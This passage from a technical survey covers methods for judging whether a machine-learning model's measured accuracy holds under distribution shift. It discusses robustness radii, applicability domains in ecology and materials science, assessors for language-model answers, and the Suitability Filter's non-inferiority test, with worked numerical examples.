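| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate but the smallest radius for the core variables. Its performance fell substantially in later years, while the other two models held up. The researchers traced much of the fall to the number of home visits, a variable that LightGBM relied on heavily and that had changed a lot. The radius was less informative about the other two models. Logistic regression had a much larger radius than the random forest, but the two performed similarly in later years.

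In the other test, a neural network and a simple rule scheduled jobs in a simulated queue. The network had a slightly lower average cost (1,869 against 1,904), but the rule had the larger radius (0.236 against 0.225). The rule also performed better when the researchers simulated five changes in how fast jobs arrived or were completed. In both tests, the researchers used the radius only to compare systems before deployment, not to accept or reject a candidate dataset.

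### Rare losses and unseen inputs

The tester has to estimate the radius from a finite sample. With 1,000 labelled images, the estimate of 0.044 nats in the example would have a standard error of about 0.011, a quarter of its size, so a cautious tester would use a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate.

Losses with no upper limit, such as costs or waiting times, make estimation harder. The dual form averages exp(λ · loss), and the best λ grows with t, so when t is large the average depends on a few very large losses. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best λ is 1 − 1/t. When t is 2 or more, exp(λ · loss) has infinite variance, and its sample average converges slowly.

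Namkoong and colleagues proved how slowly the estimation error shrinks for a class of losses with similar tails. With a sample of n losses, it shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for moderate limits but only as n^(−α/(σt)) for high ones. Here σ is the rate at which large losses become rarer, and α, between 1/2 and 1, describes the tail's shape. If the exponent is −1/4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, instead of the four times needed at −1/2. They also proved that no other estimator can do substantially better across this class.

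The divergence D(Q‖P) is also infinite if Q contains any outcomes that are impossible under P, because the factor q(z)/p(z) is infinite for them. A hospital whose new scanner produces a colour absent from the reference distribution is therefore infinitely far from that distribution, even if the classifier ignores colour. Namkoong and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they mostly work with the distribution of the losses, which often covers a continuous range. Using losses helps in calculating the radius, but not in measuring how far away a new hospital is, because its losses are unknown.

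If a classifier makes no mistakes on the reference sample, the estimated radius is infinite, because reweighting correct answers can't produce an error. The classifier could still fail on a slightly blurred image, but the calculation doesn't include such images.

### Allowing altered inputs

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow the shift to alter inputs as well as reweight them. They use *optimal transport*, which measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If an example starts with a weight of 1 and ends with a weight of w, and its input moves a squared distance d while its label stays the same, the cost is:

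θ₁ w d + θ₂ (w log w − w + 1)

The radius is the smallest average change to the data at which the expected loss reaches t. The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set how much altering inputs and reweighting them add to that average. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs can only be reweighted, and the radius is θ₂ times that of Namkoong and colleagues. If θ₂ is infinite, inputs can be altered but not reweighted.

This version also has a dual form. When every mistake has a loss of 1, it is:

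max over h ≥ 0 of { ht − θ₂ log E_P[exp(max(h − θ₁d\*(z), 0) / θ₂)] }

Here d\*(z) is the squared distance from an input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong, which is zero if the model gets the original input wrong. The calculation therefore accounts for how close correctly classified inputs are to misclassified ones.

Suppose the classifier from the earlier example again has a 10% error rate and a 20% limit, with the coefficients on moving and reweighting both set to 1. Another 10% of images are correctly classified but lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from a mistake, while the rest are very far from one. Moving this whole group would be a change of size 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The smallest change that combines moving and reweighting is about 0.0095, much less than the 0.044 for reweighting alone.

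It is hard to justify how much each kind of change should count toward the size of the shift, because the user must say how much blur is equivalent to how much change in the patient population. This choice can also change which model looks better. In tests on income data from California, Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks trained in different ways. A network trained on deliberately altered inputs was more stable when altering inputs counted little toward the size of the shift, while one trained to emphasise high-loss examples was more stable when reweighting examples counted little.

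Changing one feature at a time can still reveal weaknesses that are useful to know about. Blanchet and colleagues tested two models on the income data and found that, with an error limit of 40%, both were unusually sensitive to the feature recording whether a person was American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Training it against changes in the American Indian feature alone improved this group's accuracy more than training it against changes in all the racial features.

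*How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) applies the same idea to algorithms that sort data into groups. It calculates the smallest transport distance at which a shift of a specified kind splits a group or merges two.

### Fixing the shifts and finding the worst loss

In the converse approach, the user fixes a family of plausible shifts and calculates the highest expected loss over it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as swapping the objective and the constraint. If the family is every distribution within ρ nats of the reference, the two approaches usually give the same boundary, because the highest expected loss reaches t when ρ reaches I(t). The converse approach is more useful when the user knows something specific about the shifts to expect.

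*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a disease partly from laboratory tests. Hospitals differ in how readily their doctors order a test, even for similar patients. The paper's method lets the user vary these ordering habits while keeping the distribution of patients fixed. Among subsets of the data that have the same mix of patients and a size the user chooses, it finds the one with the highest average loss. When the researchers instead let all the features of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst-case subset had a very different age distribution.

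Even a restricted family of shifts can contain absurd ones. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple case where the worst 20% of the data, chosen this way, has every healthy patient tested and no sick patient tested. The paper instead describes shifts by explicit parameters. If η is the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a given kind of patient, the shifted log-odds are η + δ₁ for sick patients and η + δ₀ for healthy ones. The user limits the size of δ₀ and δ₁. A doctor can judge whether such a limit is realistic, since a δ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of testing by about 1.65.

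Another family consists of all subpopulations above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, find the boundary α\*, the smallest share of the data at which even the worst subpopulation has an acceptable loss. In the example with a 10% error rate and a 20% limit, a subpopulation that contains every mistake and makes up half of the data has an error rate of 20%. No subpopulation of that size can have a higher error rate, so α\* is one half. Equivalently, the criterion holds for any shift that makes no example more than twice as common.

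The brightness shift falls within this boundary, although it lies far outside the radius of 0.044 nats. Bright images become 1.8 times as common, which is under the limit of two, so the error rate can't exceed 18%. If a rare kind of image grows from 1% to 3% of the data and nothing else changes, the shift exceeds that limit, but its divergence is only 0.013 nats, well within the radius. Neither region contains the other, and a tester can clear a candidate dataset that falls inside either one.

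Li and colleagues also let users define subpopulations by chosen attributes, such as age and race, without listing the groups in advance. The tester must then estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes, and errors in these estimates can bias the result. Li and colleagues correct for this bias and argue that the similar correction by Subbaswamy and colleagues rests on a faulty proof.

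All three methods only reweight data the tester already has. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

### Placing a real candidate

To use the radius as a test, someone has to measure the candidate's divergence from the reference. The guarantee applies to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, whose divergence has two parts:

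D(Q(x, y)‖P(x, y)) = D(Q(x)‖P(x)) + E_Q[D(Q(y | x)‖P(y | x))]

Unlabelled data provide information about only the first part, the divergence between the inputs. If that divergence is 0.02 nats and the radius is 0.044, the candidate may still be outside the radius, because a change in the labelling rule could add more than the remaining 0.024. The first part is a lower bound on the total, but showing that the candidate is within the radius requires an upper bound, which needs either labels or an assumption about them.

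The usual assumption is that the labelling rule hasn't changed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines this assumption with a transport distance between the old and new inputs and a limit on how quickly the model's output can change with its input. Together these give an upper bound on the risk on the new data. The user has to supply the distance, either as a design requirement or as an upper confidence limit calculated from data.

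Even under that assumption, the divergence between two sets of images is very hard to estimate. Almost no image appears in both sets, so comparing the samples directly gives an infinite divergence, and a finite estimate requires a model of how likely each image is. Energy distance, which Betthauser and colleagues use, is easy to calculate from samples, but the radius's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Estimating the divergence is much easier when only a few recorded variables can shift, because the tester can count how often each value occurs.

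Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, define the whole acceptable region instead of a ball inside it. Their work concerns the stability of physical systems such as power grids, not the accuracy of classifiers. A context X, such as the load on a grid, determines the system's path over time, s(X). A function η measures how far that path strays from normal operation, for instance by its largest displacement, and τ is the most that the operator allows. The *safe regime* is the set of context distributions for which the probability of exceeding τ is at most α:

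{ P : Pr[η(s(X)) > τ] ≤ α when X is drawn from P }

A distribution can be very different from the reference and still belong to this set. To test whether a new distribution belongs, Zheng and colleagues train a network to turn contexts into embeddings that retain information about stability. They then compare the new distribution's embeddings with mixtures of embeddings from known stable and unstable cases, without simulating any new paths.

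The test's target false-alarm rate was 10%. Its actual rate was 14% on a simulated spring, 13% on a simulated pendulum and 10% on a power-grid benchmark. At one representative harmful shift in each system, it missed the harm in at most 2% of trials. An ordinary two-sample test on the contexts flagged the harmless shifts of the spring and pendulum in every trial.

These results assume that stable and unstable cases each keep the same distribution of embeddings and that only their proportions change. This was true in the power-grid benchmark because the researchers changed only the share of unstable cases. Without some such assumption, the data can't show whether a system will stay within the permitted probability of failure in new contexts. Zheng and colleagues construct two systems that behave identically on all the reference contexts, but only one stays within the limit under the same new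 contexts.

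## Regions of inputs in which the measured error can be relied on

A tester can also check individual inputs instead of whole distributions, by defining a region of inputs where the model's measured error should hold. The tester then judges the new dataset by how much of it falls inside that region. Environmental scientists and chemists have developed many such methods because they routinely apply models to places or materials that nobody has measured.

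### The area of applicability

Ecologists often want to map a whole continent from samples taken at a few hundred field sites. They train a model to predict a quantity, such as the number of plant species, from *predictors* known everywhere, such as temperature and rainfall. They then apply the model to every square of the map, including squares where conditions are unlike those at any sampled site. For example, one global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although none of its training samples came from either region.

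Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the *area of applicability* as the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error should hold. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts, called folds, and measures the error on each fold using a model trained on the others. The method works as follows:

1. Put the predictors on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
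2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that a predictor the model hardly uses adds little to the distance.
3. Find the distance dₖ from the new point k to the nearest training point, and divide it by d̄, the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the *dissimilarity index*, DIₖ = dₖ / d̄.
4. Calculate the same index for every training point, using the nearest training point from a different fold.
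5. Discard the outliers among these values, meaning any that lie more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the cut-off.

Suppose the middle half of the training points have index values from 0.1 to 0.3. The interquartile range is 0.2, so the tester discards values above 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the largest remaining value is 0.58, a new point with an index of 0.5 is inside the area and one with an index of 0.7 is outside.

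Step 4 uses different folds because the model predicted each training point without seeing the rest of its fold. The cross-validation error therefore comes from predictions made at these distances, and there is little evidence about the error farther out.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated tasks. They invented 81 quantities that depended on Europe's climate in known ways, drew between 25 and 100 random sampling sites, and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They knew the true values everywhere, so they could calculate the true error for the whole map. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

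In one of these tasks, with 50 sites and a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1, the root mean square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area, 0.44 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that about 3% of the map lay outside the area and contributed roughly half of the total squared error.

Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the simulations favour the method, because the simulated quantities depend only on the predictors. On real maps, much of the error may come from something the predictors leave out, which makes distance less informative. Meyer and Pebesma therefore describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

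The cut-off also depends on how the tester chooses the folds. In another simulation, the 500 training sites lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the nearest site in a different fold was usually in the same cluster, so the distances were short, the measured error was low (0.019) and the area was small. The true error inside that area was 0.022. Leaving out whole clusters gave a higher measured error (0.036) and a much larger area, inside which the true error was 0.046. The same model can therefore have two very different boundaries, each roughly right for its own error estimate.

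The area of applicability is the region of inputs where the measured error should hold, whether or not that error is acceptable. If the cross-validation error is 30% and the user can tolerate only 12%, the model fails the criterion even inside the area. To include the user's requirement, Meyer and Pebesma measure the cross-validation error at different values of the dissimilarity index and fit a rising curve to the results. The cut-off is the index value at which the curve reaches the largest acceptable error, much as in the share-price test of Akram and colleagues.

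In the simulation with clustered sites, the curve explained 82% of the variation in the cross-validation errors. Its predictions of the true error at different places inside the area were much weaker, explaining only 21% of the variation on average across the 972 tasks.

### Sparse regions inside the boundary

The dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest training point, so one unusual sample in an otherwise empty region extends the boundary as far as a hundred samples would. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count the training points within the cut-off distance of each new point. A new point with a count of zero is outside the area of applicability.

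They simulated another quantity across Europe and trained one random forest on 100 random sites and another on ten clusters of ten sites.

| Sampling sites | Share of map inside | Cross-validation error | True error inside | True error, whole map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| Clustered | 96.1% | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.11 |

The average error inside the area was lower than the cross-validation error for both models. But the true error was above the cross-validation error in the parts of the area with few similar training points, and far below it in the densest parts. The number of similar training points also predicted the true error better than the dissimilarity index did, explaining 74% of the variation with random sites and 71% with clustered sites, compared with 57% and 40% for the index.

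A real map of plant species in South America, based on 703 sites, has the same weakness. Conditions in the western Amazon are close to those at some sampled site, so the region is inside the area of applicability, but very few sites resemble it. Schumacher and colleagues expect higher errors there, but add that having few similar sites does not always mean a large error, since one sample may be enough where the mapped quantity changes little.

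A candidate dataset can have a higher error rate than the measured one even if every point is inside the boundary, because more of its points may be in the sparse part of the region. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2% in the dense part and 17% in the sparse part. If 80% of the reference data are in the dense part, the measured error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. A candidate dataset split evenly between the two parts has an error rate of 9.5%.

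### The applicability domain in materials science

Chemists and materials scientists call this kind of region the *applicability domain*. A model that predicts the strength of steel alloys, for example, has no basis for predicting the strength of polymers. Traditionally, one way to define the domain is as a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. If the training points lie on a circle, the hull includes the middle, where the model has no data.

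Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, use density instead. They place a small bump over each training point and add the bumps together, a method known as kernel density estimation. If KDE(x) is the height of the total at point x, the dissimilarity of x from the training data is:

d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / (highest KDE of any training point)

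The value is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where no training data are nearby. The domain can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces.

Schultz and colleagues use measured errors to set the cut-off on d. They repeatedly hold out part of the labelled data, sometimes at random and sometimes as whole clusters, so that some held-out points are very different from the rest. They count a prediction as acceptable if its error is smaller than the average error of always guessing the mean, then choose the cut-off that best separates acceptable from unacceptable predictions.

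*Precision* is the share of points inside the domain that meet the error limit, and *recall* is the share of acceptable points that fall inside the domain. Low precision corresponds to false clearances and low recall corresponds to false alarms, but here they concern single predictions rather than datasets. The cut-off maximises F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the results for random forests.

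| Quantity predicted | Share of all points that meet the limit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needed for impurity atoms to move through metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Artificial test function | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Effect of radiation on the brittleness of steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel alloys | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Temperature at which materials become superconducting | 62% | 62% | 100% |

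The method works well in the first two rows. In the other three, the boundary accepts practically every point, so recall is 100% and precision equals the share of all points that meet the limit. The F1 scores of these rows still look respectable, at between 0.77 and 0.85. The boundary excluded almost nothing in seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Schultz and colleagues advise users in this situation to choose a stricter cut-off that reaches the precision they need.

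In a separate test, Schultz and colleagues used d to tell materials that were chemically similar to the training data from dissimilar ones. For the data on impurity atoms, the cut-off with the best F1 had a precision of 64% and a recall of 80%. A stricter cut-off raised precision to 95% but reduced recall to 20%, so it rejected four out of five chemically similar materials.

The results were much better for groups of points. Schultz and colleagues sorted the held-out points by d, divided them into ten groups of about equal size and checked whether each group's error was below the limit. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the cut-off perfectly separated the groups below the limit from the rest. Averaging removes much of the randomness of single errors, which would also help when judging a whole dataset. However, Schultz and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same ten groups, which they warn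 can cause overfitting. Each group also contained only points of similar d, while a real dataset may mix near and distant points.

The results also depend on the user's error limit. On the artificial function, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.25 times the average error of guessing the mean lowered the best cut-off from 1.00 to 0.74. Precision rose to 97% and recall fell to 73%. With a limit of 0.01, precision was 19%, so about four in five predictions inside the domain broke the limit. Density can identify regions where a model is useless more easily than regions where it is extremely accurate.

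The method also needs held-out data that differ enough from the rest. When Schultz and colleagues generated artificial data without distinct clusters, leaving out a cluster no longer produced clearly unfamiliar points, and they could not find a sensible cut-off. The method also performed worse with many features, with F1 about 0.09 lower for larger sets of up to 1,000 features than for sets of 25 or 50. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, like those of the Camelyon17 network, would be at or beyond the top of that range. Schultz and colleagues suggest trying the method on embeddings but have not done so.

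*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies these cut-offs to models of 33 materials properties. The models are available online, and each prediction comes with a label showing whether the material is inside the domain.

### Regions of questions for language models

A language model's inputs are questions or instructions, and distance from the training data is hard to use because those data are vast and varied. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the region with an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts whether the language model will answer a question correctly. The assessor is trained on questions for which the language model's answers have already been marked. To make a prediction, it may use the new question and the internal activations that the question produces in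 the language model, but not the answer.

The user accepts a question only if the assessor's predicted probability of success is above a threshold. For a given error tolerance, this threshold is the lowest that keeps the error rate on accepted questions within the tolerance. The size of the *predictably valid region* is the share of questions accepted at this threshold.

Suppose an assessor ranks ten questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly by a language model, and the model gets the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth wrong. With a tolerance of 20%, the region covers the first seven questions, or 70% of them. One mistake in seven is an error rate of 14%, and accepting the eighth question would raise it to 25%. With a tolerance of 10% or 5%, the region covers only the first four questions, or 40%.

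A larger region can come from a more accurate language model or from a better assessor. In an illustration by Pacchiardi and colleagues, one system is right 66% of the time but its mistakes are hard to predict, while another is right 50% of the time but its mistakes are easy to predict. The second has the larger region at low error tolerances. A model that always fails has no region, even though its mistakes are perfectly predictable.

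PredictaBoard contains graded answers from 38 open language models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 5,761 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It also includes MMLU-Pro answers from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers report the size of the region at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

An assessor can learn to exclude familiar-looking questions that the language model tends to get wrong, which a distance cut-off can't do. But the assessor is itself a model and may fail on new kinds of questions. A threshold that gives a 5% error rate among accepted MMLU-Pro questions could give a much higher rate among accepted questions from another source. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore train assessors on MMLU-Pro and test them on BIG-Bench Hard as well. They cite earlier work in which language models learned to predict their own success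 reasonably well but struggled on unfamiliar tasks.

### From single points to a verdict on the dataset

All of these methods classify individual inputs, but a robustness-boundary test is meant to predict the model's performance on the whole candidate dataset. Suppose 80% of the candidate dataset's points are inside the region, where the error rate is 5%, and nothing is known about the other 20%. The points inside contribute 0.8 × 5% = 4% to the total error rate. The points outside contribute between 0%, if the model gets them all right, and 20%, if it gets them all wrong, so the total error rate is between 4% and 24%.

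More generally, if a share s of the points is inside and their error rate is e, then:

s e ≤ total error ≤ s e + (1 − s)

A clinic that requires 88% accuracy can tolerate an error rate of 12%. The model in the example meets this requirement only if its error rate outside the region is at most (12% − 4%) / 20% = 40%, and that rate is unknown. To be sure that the model meets the requirement without knowing anything about the outside points, the clinic would need at least 0.88 / 0.95, or 92.6%, of the points to be inside.

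A rule that rejects every dataset with a smaller share of its points inside the region would produce many false alarms. If the error rate inside is 5%, the lower limit on total error is at most 5%, however few points are inside. The region can therefore be used to show that a dataset meets the clinic's requirement, but not that it fails.

Labelling a small random sample of the outside points makes it possible to estimate the total error. If the model gets 30 out of 100 such points wrong, the estimated total error is 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The outside error rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, but it applies to only a fifth of the data, so it adds about 0.9 points of uncertainty to the total. With 100 labels spread over the whole dataset, the standard error would be about three points. The clinic could also use the classifier only on the inside points, where its expected error rate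 is 5%, and give the rest to a pathologist, which would take extra work.

These calculations assume that the 5% error rate still holds inside the region. If the candidate's inside points are split evenly between dense and sparse parts, as in the earlier example, their error rate is 9.5% and the range becomes 7.6% to 27.6%. A change in the labelling rule can also raise the error without moving any point across the boundary. And because the total is an average, it would not show if the outside points all belonged to one group of patients for whom the model fails.

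The share of points inside the region has an advantage over the p-value of a two-sample test, because a larger sample makes the share more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. A harmless shift therefore doesn't look worse just because there are more data.

### Counting distant points as mistakes

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the model gets every point outside the region wrong. For each new image, they calculate the average distance between its embedding and the 25 nearest training embeddings. The image counts as outside if this distance is above the 99th percentile for the validation data. In the full version, each class has its own cut-off.

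Roschewitz and Glocker combine this distance check with a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. They count an image as correctly classified only if the model is confident enough and the image is close enough to the training data. They add distance because models can be very confident about images unlike any in their training data. In one Camelyon17 model, they found a region of embeddings that contained almost no validation data but many patches from the new hospital, most of which the model misclassified.

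They tested the method on 13 image-classification tasks, with 18 to 259 models per task. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the tasks.

| Shift | Confidence only | Confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet, photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
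| PACS, photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The distance check made the estimates more accurate on most tasks, with a median error reduction of 30% across tasks. It made them less accurate on iWildCam, where the cut-offs were unreliable because the validation data lacked some animal species. On Camelyon17, a rival method that uses only the model's output probabilities and the class proportions of the reference data did even better, with an average difference of 3.1 points.

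Assuming the model is wrong on every distant image gives the upper limit of 24% in the earlier example. This assumption lowers the estimated accuracy even when the model is right, so a harmless shift can cause a false alarm. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that this may happen with very large shifts such as those in PACS. They prefer an unnecessary audit to overconfidence, and point out that users can add the new data to the validation set once they have checked the model on it.

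### Harmless extrapolation outside the boundary

A model can be right about points far from its training data if the pattern it has learned continues there. Simulations by Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, include a simple case. They drew 20,000 training points from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and assigned each point to one of two classes. The probability of the positive class at a point (x₁, x₂) was:

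p = ½ (1 + tanh(min(0, x₁) + 4x₂))

They then moved the average of x₁ from 0 to 3. Half of the new points have an x₁ above 3, a range expected to contain only about 27 of the 20,000 training points. A strict distance cut-off would put many of these new points outside the region. But x₁ is positive for 99.9% of the new points, and whenever it is positive, the term min(0, x₁) is zero and the more likely class depends only on whether x₂ is positive. A classifier that has learned this rule from the many training points with small positive x₁ can apply it correctly at much larger values.

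Bayram and Ahmed also tried other shifts and a more complicated rule in two dimensions. Random forests lost the least accuracy, between 0.1% and 2.08%. In four dimensions, the models they tested lost more than 25% in most cases. Bayram and Ahmed attribute this mainly to the complexity of the rule the models had to learn. They used the same shifts with simple and complicated rules, so a boundary based only on the inputs would have been the same for both, even where the loss of accuracy differed.

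## Testing whether accuracy stays within a stated margin

Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so their outputs on unlabelled data partly indicate how many mistakes they make. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses these outputs to test a relative criterion directly. The user sets the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, the margin m, and doesn't have to translate it into a distance.

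### From confidence signals to a verdict

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The filter computes 12 signals from the logits and probabilities. They include the highest probability, the gap between the two highest logits, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads them over many classes. The procedure is:

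1. Take labelled reference data that the developers used neither to train the classifier nor to test it. Record the signals for each prediction and whether the prediction was correct.
2. Fit a logistic model to these records. If s is the list of signals for an input, the model estimates the probability of a correct prediction as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · s + b))). Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b.
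3. Apply the logistic model to every prediction on the reference test set and on the candidate dataset.
4. Average the estimated probabilities on each dataset. These averages, A(P) for the reference and A(Q) for the candidate, are the estimated accuracies.
5. Use a one-sided Welch test to decide whether A(Q) is high enough, given the margin and the amount of data.

Welch's test compares two averages without assuming that the datasets have the same size or spread. If the datasets have n_P and n_Q points, and the estimated probabilities have standard deviations s_P and s_Q, then:

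t = (A(Q) − A(P) + m) / √(s_P² / n_P + s_Q² / n_Q)

The statistic t is the amount by which the candidate's estimated accuracy exceeds the lowest acceptable value, divided by the standard error of the difference between the averages. The filter returns "suitable" if t is above a critical value, which is about 1.65 for large samples at the 5% level, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Pouget and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic model with neural networks and other models, but this did not consistently improve the results. They suggest that the signals are already non-linear functions of the logits, so a more flexible model has little left to learn.

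### Why scarce data leads to "inconclusive"

A statistical test keeps its null hypothesis unless the data provide strong evidence against it. In the filter, the null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. The filter therefore approves a model only when there is strong evidence that accuracy has fallen by no more than the margin, and a small sample rarely provides that evidence. Non-inferiority tests, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, are usually set up the same way.

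An ordinary two-sample test instead assumes that nothing has changed, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that the model is safe. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about comparing security systems, and advises choosing the margin and sample size before looking at the results.

Monitoring systems usually treat a model as acceptable until they raise an alarm. One example is D3M, a label-free monitor based on disagreement, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025). Suppose such a monitor uses the same kind of estimates as the filter, and estimated accuracy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.81. The user's margin is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.03 because the datasets are small. The drop exceeds the margin by 0.04, or 1.33 standard errors, which is not enough for an alarm. The monitor would therefore leave the model in use,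 while the filter would withhold approval.

### A worked example

Suppose estimated accuracy is 0.90 on the reference dataset and 0.88 on the candidate, and the margin is 0.05. Suppose also that the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 on both datasets. The numerator of t is 0.88 − 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.03.

With 1,000 points in each dataset, the standard error is 0.15 × √(2/1,000) = 0.0067, so t is 4.47 and the model passes. With 50 points in each, the standard error is 0.15 × √(2/50) = 0.03, so t is 1.0 and the result is inconclusive. With these averages, each dataset would need about 140 points for the model to pass.

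If the logistic model is accurate on the reference data but overestimates accuracy on the candidate by 0.06, true accuracy on the candidate is 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82. That is 0.08 below the reference accuracy, which exceeds the 0.05 limit, so the pass with 1,000 points was incorrect.

More data makes this error more likely. If 0.90 and 0.88 are the averages the logistic model would give on unlimited data, the filter clears the model in about a quarter of samples with 50 points per dataset and about 99.8% of samples with 1,000. The standard error measures only how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows, but the overestimate stays at 0.06.

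Pouget and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the margin. If the *estimation error* Δ is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy, the adjusted margin is:

m′ = m + Δ(P) − Δ(Q)

In the example, the margin is 0.05 + 0 − 0.06 = −0.01, so estimated accuracy must be at least 0.01 higher on the candidate than on the reference. This is because an estimate of 0.91 would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.85, the lowest that the user accepts.

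| Points per dataset | Margin used | Numerator | Standard error | t | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0067 | 4.47 | Suitable |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.0067 | −4.47 | Inconclusive |

Only the difference between the two estimation errors matters. If the logistic model overestimated accuracy by 0.06 on both datasets, the errors would cancel and the original margin would be correct.

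### The guarantee and its condition

The same reasoning gives the filter's formal guarantee. True accuracy is estimated accuracy minus the estimation error, so when A(P) and A(Q) are the averages over the full distributions, these two statements are equivalent:

M(Q) < M(P) − m

A(Q) < A(P) − (m + Δ(P) − Δ(Q))

The first statement is that the model has lost more accuracy than the user allows. The second is the null hypothesis of a Welch test with the adjusted margin. If the averages behave as the test assumes, an unacceptable model will pass a test of the second statement at the 5% level at most 5% of the time.

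Choosing the right margin requires knowing Δ(Q), the estimation error on the new data. Pouget and colleagues conclude that if this error is unknown or not small, nobody can choose the right margin, and the filter has no guaranteed limit on false clearances. The logistic model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, nine in ten of the predictions it rates at 0.9 should be correct. Developers can check and correct calibration on labelled reference data, but the correction may not hold after the data shifts.

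There is an exception if the candidate data come from a subpopulation of the reference data, such as one group of patients. Developers can then use *multicalibration*, which makes the probabilities accurate in many subpopulations at once. The filter is also designed only for covariate shift, and Pouget and colleagues warn that it doesn't address label shift.

In other cases, they propose that the model's owner periodically label a small sample from a potential user and measure the estimation error on it. A small sample gives only a rough correction. With 100 labels in the example, the measured error would have a standard error of about four points, so the adjusted margin could easily come out at −5 or +3 points instead of −1. A sample from one hospital may also give the wrong correction for another.

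### Results on real shifts

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero, so any loss of accuracy counted as a failure. They did not adjust the margin for estimation errors. For FMoW, a dataset of satellite images of land use, they split the data by year and region into 16 folds from the same period as the training data and 30 from later years. They paired each candidate fold with many choices of reference data and three trained models, which gave nearly 29,000 experiments.

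In about 8,400 of these, accuracy was more than three points lower on the candidate than on the reference, and the filter never approved the model. It wrongly approved the model in a few cases where the drop was smaller. When accuracy had risen by up to three points, it often returned "inconclusive" for an acceptable model. It approved more than 80% of models whose accuracy had risen by over three points, and all of those whose accuracy had risen by over six.

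The table shows how often the verdicts were right at the 5% level. The false clearance rate is the share of unacceptable cases that the filter approved.

| Dataset | Candidate data | Correct verdicts | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | In-distribution | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW | Shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1 | In-distribution | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| RxRx1 | Shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
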